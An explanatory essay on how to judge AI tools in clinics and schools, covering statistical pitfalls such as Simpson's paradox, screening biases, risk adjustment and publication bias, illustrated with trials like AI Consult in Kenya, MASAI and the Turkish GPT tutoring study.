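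Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (interval $0.04 to $0.25), out of an average of nearly $4. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often in both groups, so those using the tool may have chosen cheaper ones. After subtracting the running cost, the tool saves $0.11 per patient, but the researchers compared costs across several kinds of medicine after the trial had ended, which makes a chance finding more likely. The running cost also excludes building the software, connecting it to the record system, training staff and monitoring the tool. The saving is promising, but a clinic deciding whether to buy the tool would need to know the full cost.

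### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Patients did slightly worse with AI Consult on the raw percentages but better on the adjusted odds ratio. This can happen when the two groups are distributed differently across clinics. In the made-up figures below, the tool lowers the failure rate in each of two clinics.

| | Patients without AI | Failures without AI | Patients with AI | Failures with AI |
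|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 3,000 | 90 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 3,000 | 30 (1%) | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 70 (1.75%) | 4,000 | 98 (2.45%) |

Overall, the AI group has more failures because most of its patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids this problem.

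The real trial had similar imbalances. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, Pipeline supplied 90 and 585, and Kawangware supplied 329 and 24. Random assignment had balanced the number of clinicians overall, but with only six or seven per clinic, chance could easily leave one clinic with mostly AI users. Uneven numbers would reverse the result only if the clinics or clinicians that contributed more AI patients already had higher failure rates, which is the most likely explanation for the reversal.

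The adjusted result is the better guide because it accounts for differences between the groups being compared. However, it depends on a statistical model that spreads 196 failures over 16 clinics and 103 clinicians, or about two failures per clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but some of this agreement is built in because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics. A trial that randomised clinicians separately within each clinic would have relied less on statistical adjustment.

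The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives the failure rates as 2.2 and 2.0 per cent but leaves out the adjusted figure.

### What a non-significant result can hide

Neither the raw nor the adjusted comparison was statistically significant, which people often misread as showing that the tool makes no difference. The interval for the absolute difference runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Most of that range represents fewer failures, and 13 fewer would be a large benefit where only about 20 per 1,000 fail.

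The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Few interventions in primary care do that well. If AI Consult had truly cut failures from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, a trial of this size would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of a significant result. The trial was therefore likely to find no significant benefit even if AI Consult was worth having. Its results do make both very large benefits and substantial harm to this outcome unlikely.

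The same caution applies to safety. Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went into hospital, and no reviewer blamed the tool for any of these events. The paper's summary calls the assistance "safe", but "no sign of harm" would have been fairer. The odds ratio for death or hospitalisation, also 0.77, has an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a 70 per cent cut in the odds to a near doubling. The researchers themselves write that the absence of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.

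### Rare events and sample size

Death and hospitalisation are the events patients care about most, and also the hardest to study in primary care. In each group of the Kenyan trial, 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of patients had one or the other. Suppose an AI tool really does lower the rate from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent, a cut of a quarter. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

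Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.004 and 0.003. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The first term is 7.84. The square bracket is 0.006975, which divided by the squared difference, 0.000001, gives 6,975. Multiplying this by 7.84 gives about 55,000 patients in each group, or 110,000 in total. Because the difference is squared, halving it makes the trial roughly four times as large.

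That figure assumes that researchers randomise patients individually. Agweyu and colleagues enlarged their sample by half to allow for clustering, which means that patients of the same clinician tend to be alike. The same allowance would bring the larger trial to about 164,000 patients. It assumes about 90 patients per clinician, so the trial would need about 1,800 clinicians, compared with 103 in the Kenyan trial. PATH, the health organisation that sponsored the Kenyan trial, considered extending it to measure serious events. Two outside academics estimated that detecting modest differences would take more than 100,000 patients, and the trial stopped at its planned size.

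Trials need fewer patients where deaths are common. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* describes a planned trial of software that checks X-rays of very ill patients for misplaced tubes and collapsed lungs. In the intensive care units at one of the hospitals, 28 per cent of patients die. Detecting a fall to 25 per cent would take 5,450 patients in each group, including an allowance for clustering. That is a tenth of the number in the primary care example, even though the relative effect is much smaller. But many of these patients die of causes that no X-ray program could affect, so the planners expect to revise the main outcome after a pilot, perhaps to the time staff take to notice a misplaced tube.

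### Process measures, composites or patients' outcomes

Given these numbers, there is a serious case for judging AI tools by process. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the AI Consult trial, argues in the University of Birmingham release that many patients in primary care have illnesses that clear up by themselves, so even much better clinical reasoning changes few outcomes. A tool like AI Consult also covers every condition seen in the clinic, so measuring blood pressure control would capture its effect on only one disease. If good diagnosis and treatment help patients, as most of medicine assumes, then requiring proof that a tool reduces deaths and admissions could keep a useful one out of clinics for years.

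In Kenya, though, the tool directly affected the records that the panel rated, and clinicians could copy its wording into them. Measures that depended less on the text of the records hardly changed. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, clinicians used antibiotics correctly for 46 per cent without the tool and 42 per cent with it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 5.5 per cent of the adults assessed without the tool and 4.7 per cent with it, and malnutrition in 36 and 38 per cent of the young children assessed. None of these differences was significant, and some of the groups were small, so they don't show that the tool failed. But if care had improved as much as the notes did, at least a few of these figures would probably be clearly better with the tool.

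Better advice cannot help patients whose clinicians do not act on it, which may explain part of the gap. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. It rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought their decision unjustified in 72 per cent of cases.

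A composite outcome counts any of several events. Treatment failure in the Kenyan trial was one, and it produced 196 events, compared with 31 for death and hospitalisation alone. But it counts a return visit the same as a death. If a tool prevented 20 return visits and caused five deaths, the composite would improve by 15. Researchers can give the events different weights, for instance in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), but then the result depends on the weights. Some components are also ambiguous. A clinician prompted by AI may tell more patients to come back if they are no better in a week, which is good practice, but some of those patients would then count as failures. A composite should at least come with a separate count for each component.

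Those who insist on measuring patients' outcomes have the stronger argument when a tool is claimed to improve health, because software can spread widely at little cost before anyone knows whether it helps patients. Process measures are good enough for deciding whether to continue testing a tool, or for choosing between two, provided the data come from records the tool does not write, such as pharmacy or laboratory records. Researchers can make outcome trials cheaper by enrolling only high-risk patients, combining trials from several clinic networks, or randomising the roll-out of a tool that an organisation is going to install anyway and taking deaths and admissions from existing records.

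### Cancers found at screening

Screening seems to avoid the problem of distant outcomes, because an AI program that reads scans can find more cancers and each one looks like a success. The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening was MASAI, in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 105,934 women randomised in the trial. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and marked suspicious areas for them.

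Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the gain did not come from recalling more healthy women.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. If the difference is real, about 4,800 women would need AI-supported screening for one to avoid an interval cancer. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher, and the upper limit of 18 per cent just meets that test. This result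 is useful because the AI method also takes less of radiologists' time. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states without qualification that AI cuts later diagnoses by 12 per cent, which the trial did not establish.

More detected cancers do not necessarily mean more lives saved, for three reasons. The simplest is lead time, the time between diagnosis by screening and when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. A woman who finds a lump at 62 and dies of the cancer at 66 dies four years after diagnosis. If screening had found the same cancer at 59 and treatment had worked no better, she would still have died at 66, but seven years after diagnosis. Among 100 women like her, five-year survival would rise from 0 to 100 per cent, although none of them would live longer.

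Length bias arises because screening is more likely to catch slow-growing cancers than fast-growing ones. Suppose one kind of tumour is visible on a scan for six months before it causes symptoms, and another for four years. Screening every two years will catch about a quarter of the first kind and all of the second. The cancers found at screening will look less deadly than those found through symptoms, even if early treatment makes no difference.

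Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have troubled a woman in her lifetime. She gains nothing and may go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry. Doctors can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so hospitals count them as cures.

The published rates from the MASAI trial imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) mentions a similar increase, 29 per cent, from an earlier analysis. The rates also imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. So screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal.

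Chance may account for some of the 65 extra cancers. Without the AI, the rest would have been found after the two years or not at all. Later screening rounds can help to distinguish these two possibilities. If the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, the other group's total should catch up. A gap that remains after many years suggests overdiagnosis.

Sensitivity cannot settle the question, because finding harmless cancers also raises it. If screening had found 65 more harmless cancers in the comparison group and nothing else had changed, sensitivity there would have risen from 73.8 to 77.9 per cent. The interval cancer rate is a better measure because finding harmless cancers does not lower it.

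Some of the results are encouraging. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were large or advanced (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and the numbers are small. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and which doctors most often suspect of being overdiagnosed. This offers only limited reassurance about overdiagnosis, because very few in-situ cancers appear between screening rounds, so sensitivity for them can change little however many the program finds. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* describes the trial as the first time AI has improved the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. That may prove true, but MASAI has measured how well screening finds cancers and has not yet shown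 that fewer women die.

### Trials that counted deaths

Counting deaths from any cause, from the day of randomisation, avoids all three problems and needs no panel of experts. Few researchers have done it. In 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol reviewed the 88 published randomised trials of medical AI and found none whose main goal was to reduce deaths.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. A program read each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients in the alert group had died, against 4.3 per cent in the control group. The risk difference is 0.7 percentage points, and the number needed to treat is about 143. The hazard ratio,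 which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99.

Nearly all the benefit was among patients whose ECGs the program rated as high risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. In this group the hazard ratio was 0.69, and Topol puts the gain at seven lives per 100 patients, a number needed to treat of about 14. These patients also received more intensive care than high-risk patients whose doctors had no warning, but nobody knows exactly which treatments prevented the deaths. Deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4 to 0.2 per cent, which accounts for only about two of the seven lives, so the program seems to have identified people who were gravely ill with a range of conditions.

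This is the best evidence so far that an AI alert can save lives, but it comes from one trial, and the upper limit of the result is very close to 1. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial in its field that reported fewer deaths as its main result. A similar trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, had less encouraging results. It tested an ECG program designed to detect hearts that pump weakly. With the program, 4.3 per cent of patients died, compared with 4.5 per cent without it, and the hazard ratio was 1.00. Doctors would normally respond to such a warning by ordering a heart ultrasound, but they ordered one for 17 per cent of patients in both groups. Since the warnings had not changed what doctors did, there was little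 reason to expect fewer deaths.

A larger trial reported a bigger effect, though its method of counting deaths needs scrutiny. The CONCERN program infers how worried nurses are about a patient from the timing and frequency of their notes, and shows the whole team a green, yellow or red score. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 hospital units in the United States, with 60,893 hospital stays. They reported 181 deaths in units with the scores and 265 in units without, and a 36 per cent lower risk of death after adjustment. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* led with the 36 per cent figure when *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

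The figures of 181 and 265 leave out some deaths, because the researchers counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the patient's stay. Someone who developed sepsis, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive care unexpectedly, and died a week later, was not counted. Unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25 per cent more likely with the scores. If the CONCERN scores led staff to move dying patients to intensive care sooner, some deaths would have dropped out of the count without anyone being saved.

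A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain the whole effect. At the rate in the comparison units, the CONCERN units would have had about 314 deaths of this kind, 133 more than they did. They had only about 58 more transfers than the comparison rate implies, so even if all of those extra patients had died, more than half of the gap would remain. Sepsis as a first event was also less common with CONCERN. Excluding patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any event could also have exaggerated the effect. If the scores led doctors to discuss such orders earlier, more dying patients would have been left out of the count in the CONCERN units. CONCERN probably saved lives, but it is hard to say how many without a count of everyone who died in hospital, whatever happened to them first.

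### Case mix and risk adjustment

Case mix is the mixture of mild and severe cases that a service treats. A hospital wing that uses AI will have fewer deaths than one that doesn't if its patients were healthier to start with. Randomising enough patients deals with this, but randomising a few dozen wards may not. In the CONCERN trial, 12 of the comparison units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the units with the scores. NEJM Journal Watch reports raw death rates of 0.55 per cent with the scores and 0.95 per cent without, and a number needed to treat of 250. Applying the adjusted reduction of 36 per cent to the 0.95 per cent rate gives a number needed to treat of nearly 300.

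Risk adjustment tries to correct for case mix. In a common version, analysts use past records to predict each patient's chance of dying, based on factors such as age, diagnoses and test results, and add up the chances to get an expected number of deaths. Suppose a ward with an AI alert has 40 deaths among 1,000 patients and a ward without one has 30. If the expected numbers were 50 and 30, the AI ward did better despite having more deaths, because it had 20 per cent fewer than expected and the other ward had as many as expected.

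Risk adjustment can considerably reduce an apparent benefit. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier* describes a study in *NEJM AI* of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals, before and after the hospitals began sending automatic alerts to emergency teams. The death rate fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent, a 24 per cent fall in the odds of death. After risk adjustment, the fall in the odds was 18 per cent, which suggests that about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from treating less severely ill patients. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes over the period, including the staff training that came with the alerts, could account for part of the remaining fall.

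Risk adjustment relies on patient records, which an AI tool may change. If a note-taking program records diagnoses that busy doctors used to leave out, the same patients will look sicker. Expected deaths might rise from 50 to 55, and a ward with 50 actual deaths would appear to have improved by 9 per cent. Analysts can guard against this by predicting risk from data collected before the tool was in use, or from measurements such as blood tests. Risk adjustment cannot correct for deliberate selection, such as when surgeons avoid high-risk patients to protect their published results.

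The worst problems arise when a study groups patients by the treatment they received. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 ward patients for whom a program had raised an alert. The AI group was the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, and the rest were the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the AI group, at 1.06 per cent against 2.07. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had reassessed them, would be counted as usual care. The percentages correspond to about 15 and 31 arrests, so eight such patients would be enough to produce the entire difference. Adjusting for age or illness does not fix this, because the bias comes from how the groups were defined. The trial *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for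 General Ward Patients* will test this type of alert with a randomised, staggered roll-out, which removes that bias.

### Patients who drop out of the count

Patients who drop out of a study can also make a treatment look more successful than it was, since those who died, got worse or lost faith in the clinic are often the hardest to reach. Suppose 100 patients start treatment with an AI-guided plan, the clinic loses contact with 20, and 72 of the other 80 recover. The clinic can report a recovery rate of 90 per cent by counting only the patients it reached, but if none of the missing 20 recovered, the true rate is 72 per cent.

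The Kenyan trial followed up nearly all its patients, but lost track of 61 with AI Consult and 29 without. Agweyu and colleagues left these patients out of the analysis, which is common when so few are missing. But treatment failures were so rare that even 90 missing patients could affect the comparison. If all 61 had failed treatment and none of the 29 had, the raw failure rates would be 3.4 per cent with the tool and 2.0 without. In the reverse case, they would be 2.1 and 2.6. Neither extreme is likely. If a tenth of the missing patients in each group had failed, the rates would barely change, at 2.3 per cent with the tool and 2.1 without.

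The researchers also excluded 254 patients who had seen more than one clinician in the same group. Clinicians tend to pass difficult cases to colleagues, so these patients may have been sicker than average, but the two groups lost similar numbers (130 and 124), which limits the bias. A clinic without a research team can guard against bias by fixing its list of patients on the day they first attend and reporting how many in each group it could not trace. For deaths and admissions, it can check hospital and civil records, which do not depend on reaching patients by phone.

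## Counting successful outcomes in education

Like hospitals, schools that count successes have to decide what counts as a success, what denominator to use, what period to cover and who judges the outcome. They also have to decide whether pupils may use the AI during the test.

A school can measure how well pupils do with the AI's help, how well they do without it straight afterwards, or how well they do without it months later. Suppose a pupil solves nine equations out of ten with a chatbot, five without it the same afternoon, and three without it the following term. The first score measures the pupil and the chatbot working together. A school that wants its pupils to know algebra needs the last score, but often has only the first, because the tutoring software records it automatically.

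### Performance with and without the AI

An experiment at a large high school in Turkey shows how far these measures can diverge. In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*). In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

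Only the practice period differed between groups. Some classes had their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils commonly make. Independent graders marked the work. In the table, the figure for each AI group is the average of the group with books plus the estimated effect.

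| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Unaided exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with the textbook, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The fall was 5.4 marks, or about 0.2 SD, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 10 marks. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam scores about the same. The interval for its effect on exam scores runs from a loss of about three marks to a gain of about two, so the safeguards seem to have prevented most of the harm without producing a detectable benefit. A school that looked only at practice scores would have ranked the textbook last, even though students who used it did better on the exam than those who used GPT Base.

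GPT Base answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Pupils lost many marks in practice because of its mistakes in reasoning, but they did not do clearly worse in the exam on the problems where it made more of them. Bastani and colleagues therefore think that the main cause was pupils relying on the chatbot for answers. If so, a more accurate model would not solve the problem, because its answers would be just as easy to copy.

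Two other indicators that schools like would not have shown the harm. Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and pupils with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have otherwise. Both tools also narrowed the gap between weak and strong pupils during practice, but not in the exam.

The study, published in PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, covers one school and an early model, but research on programming courses shows a similar pattern. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 students. The AI group scored 0.76 SD higher than the comparison group in studies that let it use AI in the exam, and 0.06 SD lower in studies that did not (interval from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher). The pooled gain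 of 0.14 SD describes neither situation. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Those 20 also show gains while pupils have the AI and mixed results once they do not.

Letting people use AI in a test can be reasonable. Working programmers use it every day, and an exam that bans it measures their performance in a situation they may seldom face. If a course exists to teach students to produce good software with AI, their assisted work is the right outcome to measure. But if only one group has AI, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the tool. A fairer test gives AI to both groups and compares how well each course taught them to use it, including whether they notice its errors. For reading, basic maths and anything that later lessons build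 on, unaided performance seems the better main outcome, because pupils who cannot do the work themselves will have trouble judging what the AI gives them.

Unaided performance months later is an even better measure, but far fewer studies include it. The Turkish pupils took their exam minutes after practising, so the results do not show what they remembered at the end of the year. A delayed test could favour a different tool, because practice that feels hard at the time can produce longer-lasting learning. A tutor that makes practice easy may therefore produce good results on the day but poor ones months later. Schools can check this with little extra work by adding a few questions from each old topic to an ordinary supervised test the following term, and comparing pupils who had the tutor with pupils who did not.

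### Use mistaken for learning

Pupils also have to use a tutor to learn from it. Khanmigo is an AI tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy added to its maths practice software. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their existing daily remedial maths sessions. They had Khanmigo set up to coach pupils rather than give them answers.

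Pupils assigned to Khan Academy practice with the Khanmigo tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. A gain of 0.07 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 53rd percentile. Oreopoulos and Low note that Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains, and Barshay (2026) reported in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the AI added no benefit. That is probably right, but the trial randomised the practice software and the tutor together, so the evidence comparing the programme with practice alone is weaker than the evidence for the gain. A trial that gave Khan Academy to every pupil and Khanmigo to a random half would measure the tutor's separate effect.

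One explanation for the missing benefit is that pupils hardly talked to the tutor. The median pupil sent Khanmigo a message on only a third of the days they practised. Pupils turned to it in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Because 96 per cent of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, a school that counted each of them as a successful outcome would have reported almost complete success.

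Oreopoulos and Low also estimate that a full year of active participation would raise scores by 0.14 SD. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" this number. It is a fair estimate of what the programme might do for pupils who take part fully. But a district that buys the programme for everyone should plan on 0.06 to 0.08 SD, unless it has a tested way of getting more pupils to take part.

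Getting pupils to take part is difficult even with staff in the room. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading program with 355 primary school pupils. Some pupils used the program alone, while others had an in-person helper who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. Among pupils working alone, 39 per cent in one district and 47 per cent in the other never opened the program, although both districts had set aside time for it. Counting those pupils, average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, compared with the supplier's recommendation of at least 30.

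The helpers raised the number of stories pupils read by 71 per cent in one district and 80 per cent in the other. These percentages are large because the starting point was low. In the first district, pupils went from reading 0.28 stories a week to 0.48, and spent about 22 more minutes on the program over the whole trial. Reading scores did not improve in either district. The trials provide little evidence on whether the program would work for a child who used it for half an hour a week, since hardly any did.

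Records of use are still worth keeping because they help explain disappointing test results. They show whether a school's pupils used the tutor heavily and learned nothing or never logged in, which are different problems. But comparing heavy users with light users does not measure the tutor's effect, because the two groups may already differ. In the reading trials, pupils who opened the program when working alone tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education.

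### Gains in Sierra Leone

Pupils used the AI far more when teachers built it into their lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random within each school and grade, were assigned to use Guided Learning in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. This mode of Google's Gemini chatbot mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. Pupils worked in pairs, and teachers set the topic, led a discussion and summed up at the end.

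Test scores rose by 0.258 SD more in the Gemini classes than in the others, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.027 to 0.488. That range runs from a trivial gain to one of the largest in education research. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, the trial's public registration (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), gives 0.257 SD as the smallest effect the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting. If the true effect were half as large, the trial would usually have missed it, and would have reached significance only when chance inflated the estimate. The gain is probably real, but a repeat of the trial could easily find a smaller one.

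The design has several strengths. The same teachers taught both kinds of class, and the Gemini sessions used ordinary maths lesson time instead of adding to it. An outside organisation wrote the test and scored it without knowing which classes had used Gemini. But the comparison classes had standard lessons, so the result is the effect of a whole package, which included devices, pair work, structured lesson plans and daily visits from field staff to help. Pair work with printed questions might have produced part of the gain. Google and Fab AI describe the intervention as an integrated approach in which teachers were essential.

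Stronger pupils gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting score above the average. A pupil who began one SD above average could expect to gain about 0.45 SD, and one who began one SD below, about 0.06 SD. A ministry that wants to help pupils who have fallen behind would learn little from the average of 0.258 SD. The researchers plan to work on this problem in later trials.

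*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) treats use as a success in its own right, calling engagement as promising as the test results. Attendance records show that 69 per cent of pupils spent at least the requested 12 hours with Gemini. The paper compares this with the 5 per cent typical of voluntary educational technology and takes it as a sign that pupils enjoyed the lessons. Teachers did describe great enthusiasm, but pupils used Gemini in timetabled maths lessons, not by choice, so the 69 per cent mainly shows that teachers kept to the plan.

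### Test content and the comparison group in Nigeria

A test that closely follows a programme's own lessons tends to show a larger effect than a broad test does. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, evaluated an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, first-year senior secondary pupils could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the pupils on task.

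The final test contained mostly English questions, with some on AI and some on digital skills. The measured effect depended on which questions the researchers counted.

| Measure | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Whole final test | 0.31 |
| AI questions only | 0.31 |
| English questions only | 0.24 |
| Digital skills questions only | 0.14 |
| The schools' own end-of-year English exam | 0.21 |

Pupils who had spent 18 hours with a chatbot naturally knew more about chatbots than pupils who had not. That knowledge may be useful, but the programme was meant to teach English, so the 0.24 SD gain in English is a better measure of its success than the 0.31 SD that opens the paper's results. The school exam is a better measure still, because the schools ran it independently and it covered the whole year's work, most of which the programme had never touched. The 0.21 SD gain on that exam is the most persuasive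 result in the study.

The comparison group had no extra sessions, so the trial shows that adding 18 hours of supervised English practice with AI worked better than adding none, but not that AI works better than 18 hours with a workbook, a reading group or older practice software. De Simone and colleagues argue that the additional teacher time cannot explain the gain, because human tutoring does little unless groups are small. They may be right, but pupils also spent the additional time on English, and the researchers propose a future trial that includes a group taught by tutors without technology.

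Only 64 per cent of pupils offered the programme and 50 per cent of the rest took the final test. In the worst case, the extra test-takers in the AI group were all its best pupils. Removing the top 22 per cent of that group's test-takers would make the two shares equal and, if scores follow a bell curve, lower the group's average by about 0.38 SD, more than the whole effect. De Simone and colleagues ran a check of this kind and report that the effect stayed positive. Giving more weight to pupils who resembled the missing ones also changed the result little. The absences probably do not account for the entire gain, but they make its size less certain than the published margins suggest. Leaving out one large school also cuts the effect on the whole test from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

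### Converting test scores into years of schooling

Few people know what 0.25 SD means, so researchers often translate it into time. Google and Fab AI equate their 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning progress, and Ghahramani describes this as progress achieved within the eight-week trial. De Simone and colleagues equate 0.238 SD, the unrounded English result, with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria. The calculation is a single division:

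equivalent years = effect of the programme in SD ÷ SD that a reference group normally gains in a year

The Nigerian figure implies that pupils normally gain about 0.16 SD a year (0.238 ÷ 1.5). The result depends heavily on the yearly gain assumed. The table applies three possible yearly gains to three of the trials, using 0.07 SD for Tennessee.

| Trial | If pupils normally gain 0.1 SD a year | 0.2 SD a year | 0.4 SD a year |
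|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (0.258 SD) | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| Nigeria, English (0.238 SD) | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| Tennessee (0.07 SD) | 0.7 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |

The less pupils normally learn in a year, the more years of learning the same programme appears to add. The same test gain counts as 2.6 years of learning where schools teach little and about eight months where they teach more. A large figure can therefore reflect poor ordinary schooling more than the effect of the AI.

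The division also mixes different kinds of test. Yearly gains usually come from broad assessments on which pupils improve slowly, while a trial's test may follow the curriculum taught during the trial, on which pupils improve quickly even with ordinary lessons. It is fairest to measure the extra gain against the comparison group's progress on the same test. Suppose the ordinary classes in an eight-week trial gained 0.3 SD and the AI classes gained 0.258 SD more. The AI classes would then have learned what would have taken the ordinary classes about seven additional weeks (0.258 ÷ 0.3 × 8). That would be an excellent result, but far less than 1.7 years of additional learning.

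Converted figures can also hide assumptions about the future. De Simone and colleagues adjust their result for the quality of Nigerian schooling and get 0.3 years of high-quality education if the gain lasts one year, or 0.9 if it lasts for the three remaining years of school. They did not retest the pupils later, so nobody knows which figure is closer, and their estimates of learning per dollar have the same uncertainty. They also predict that a full school year of perfect attendance would add 2.2 SD, enough to lift an average pupil above almost 99 per cent of the others. The prediction assumes that each of 72 sessions would help as much as the first 12 did, and it seems far too optimistic.

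An evaluation can avoid most of this by reporting the effect in marks and in SD, with its interval, alongside the comparison group's progress. If a minister wants a figure in years, the evaluation should also give the yearly gain used to calculate it.

### Why published averages are too high

A school without a trial of its own might turn to a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. Dozens of meta-analyses report large benefits from AI in education. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 of them and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, which arises when studies with impressive results are more likely to be published than others.

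Publication bias can inflate an average without anyone faking data. Suppose a tool truly raises scores by 0.2 SD and many teams test it, each with 50 pupils in the AI group and 50 in the comparison group. In trials this small, chance alone moves the result by about 0.2 SD in either direction. Only about one team in six will find a statistically significant gain, and chance will have inflated most of those teams' results. If journals publish only the significant gains, the average published effect will be about 0.5 SD.

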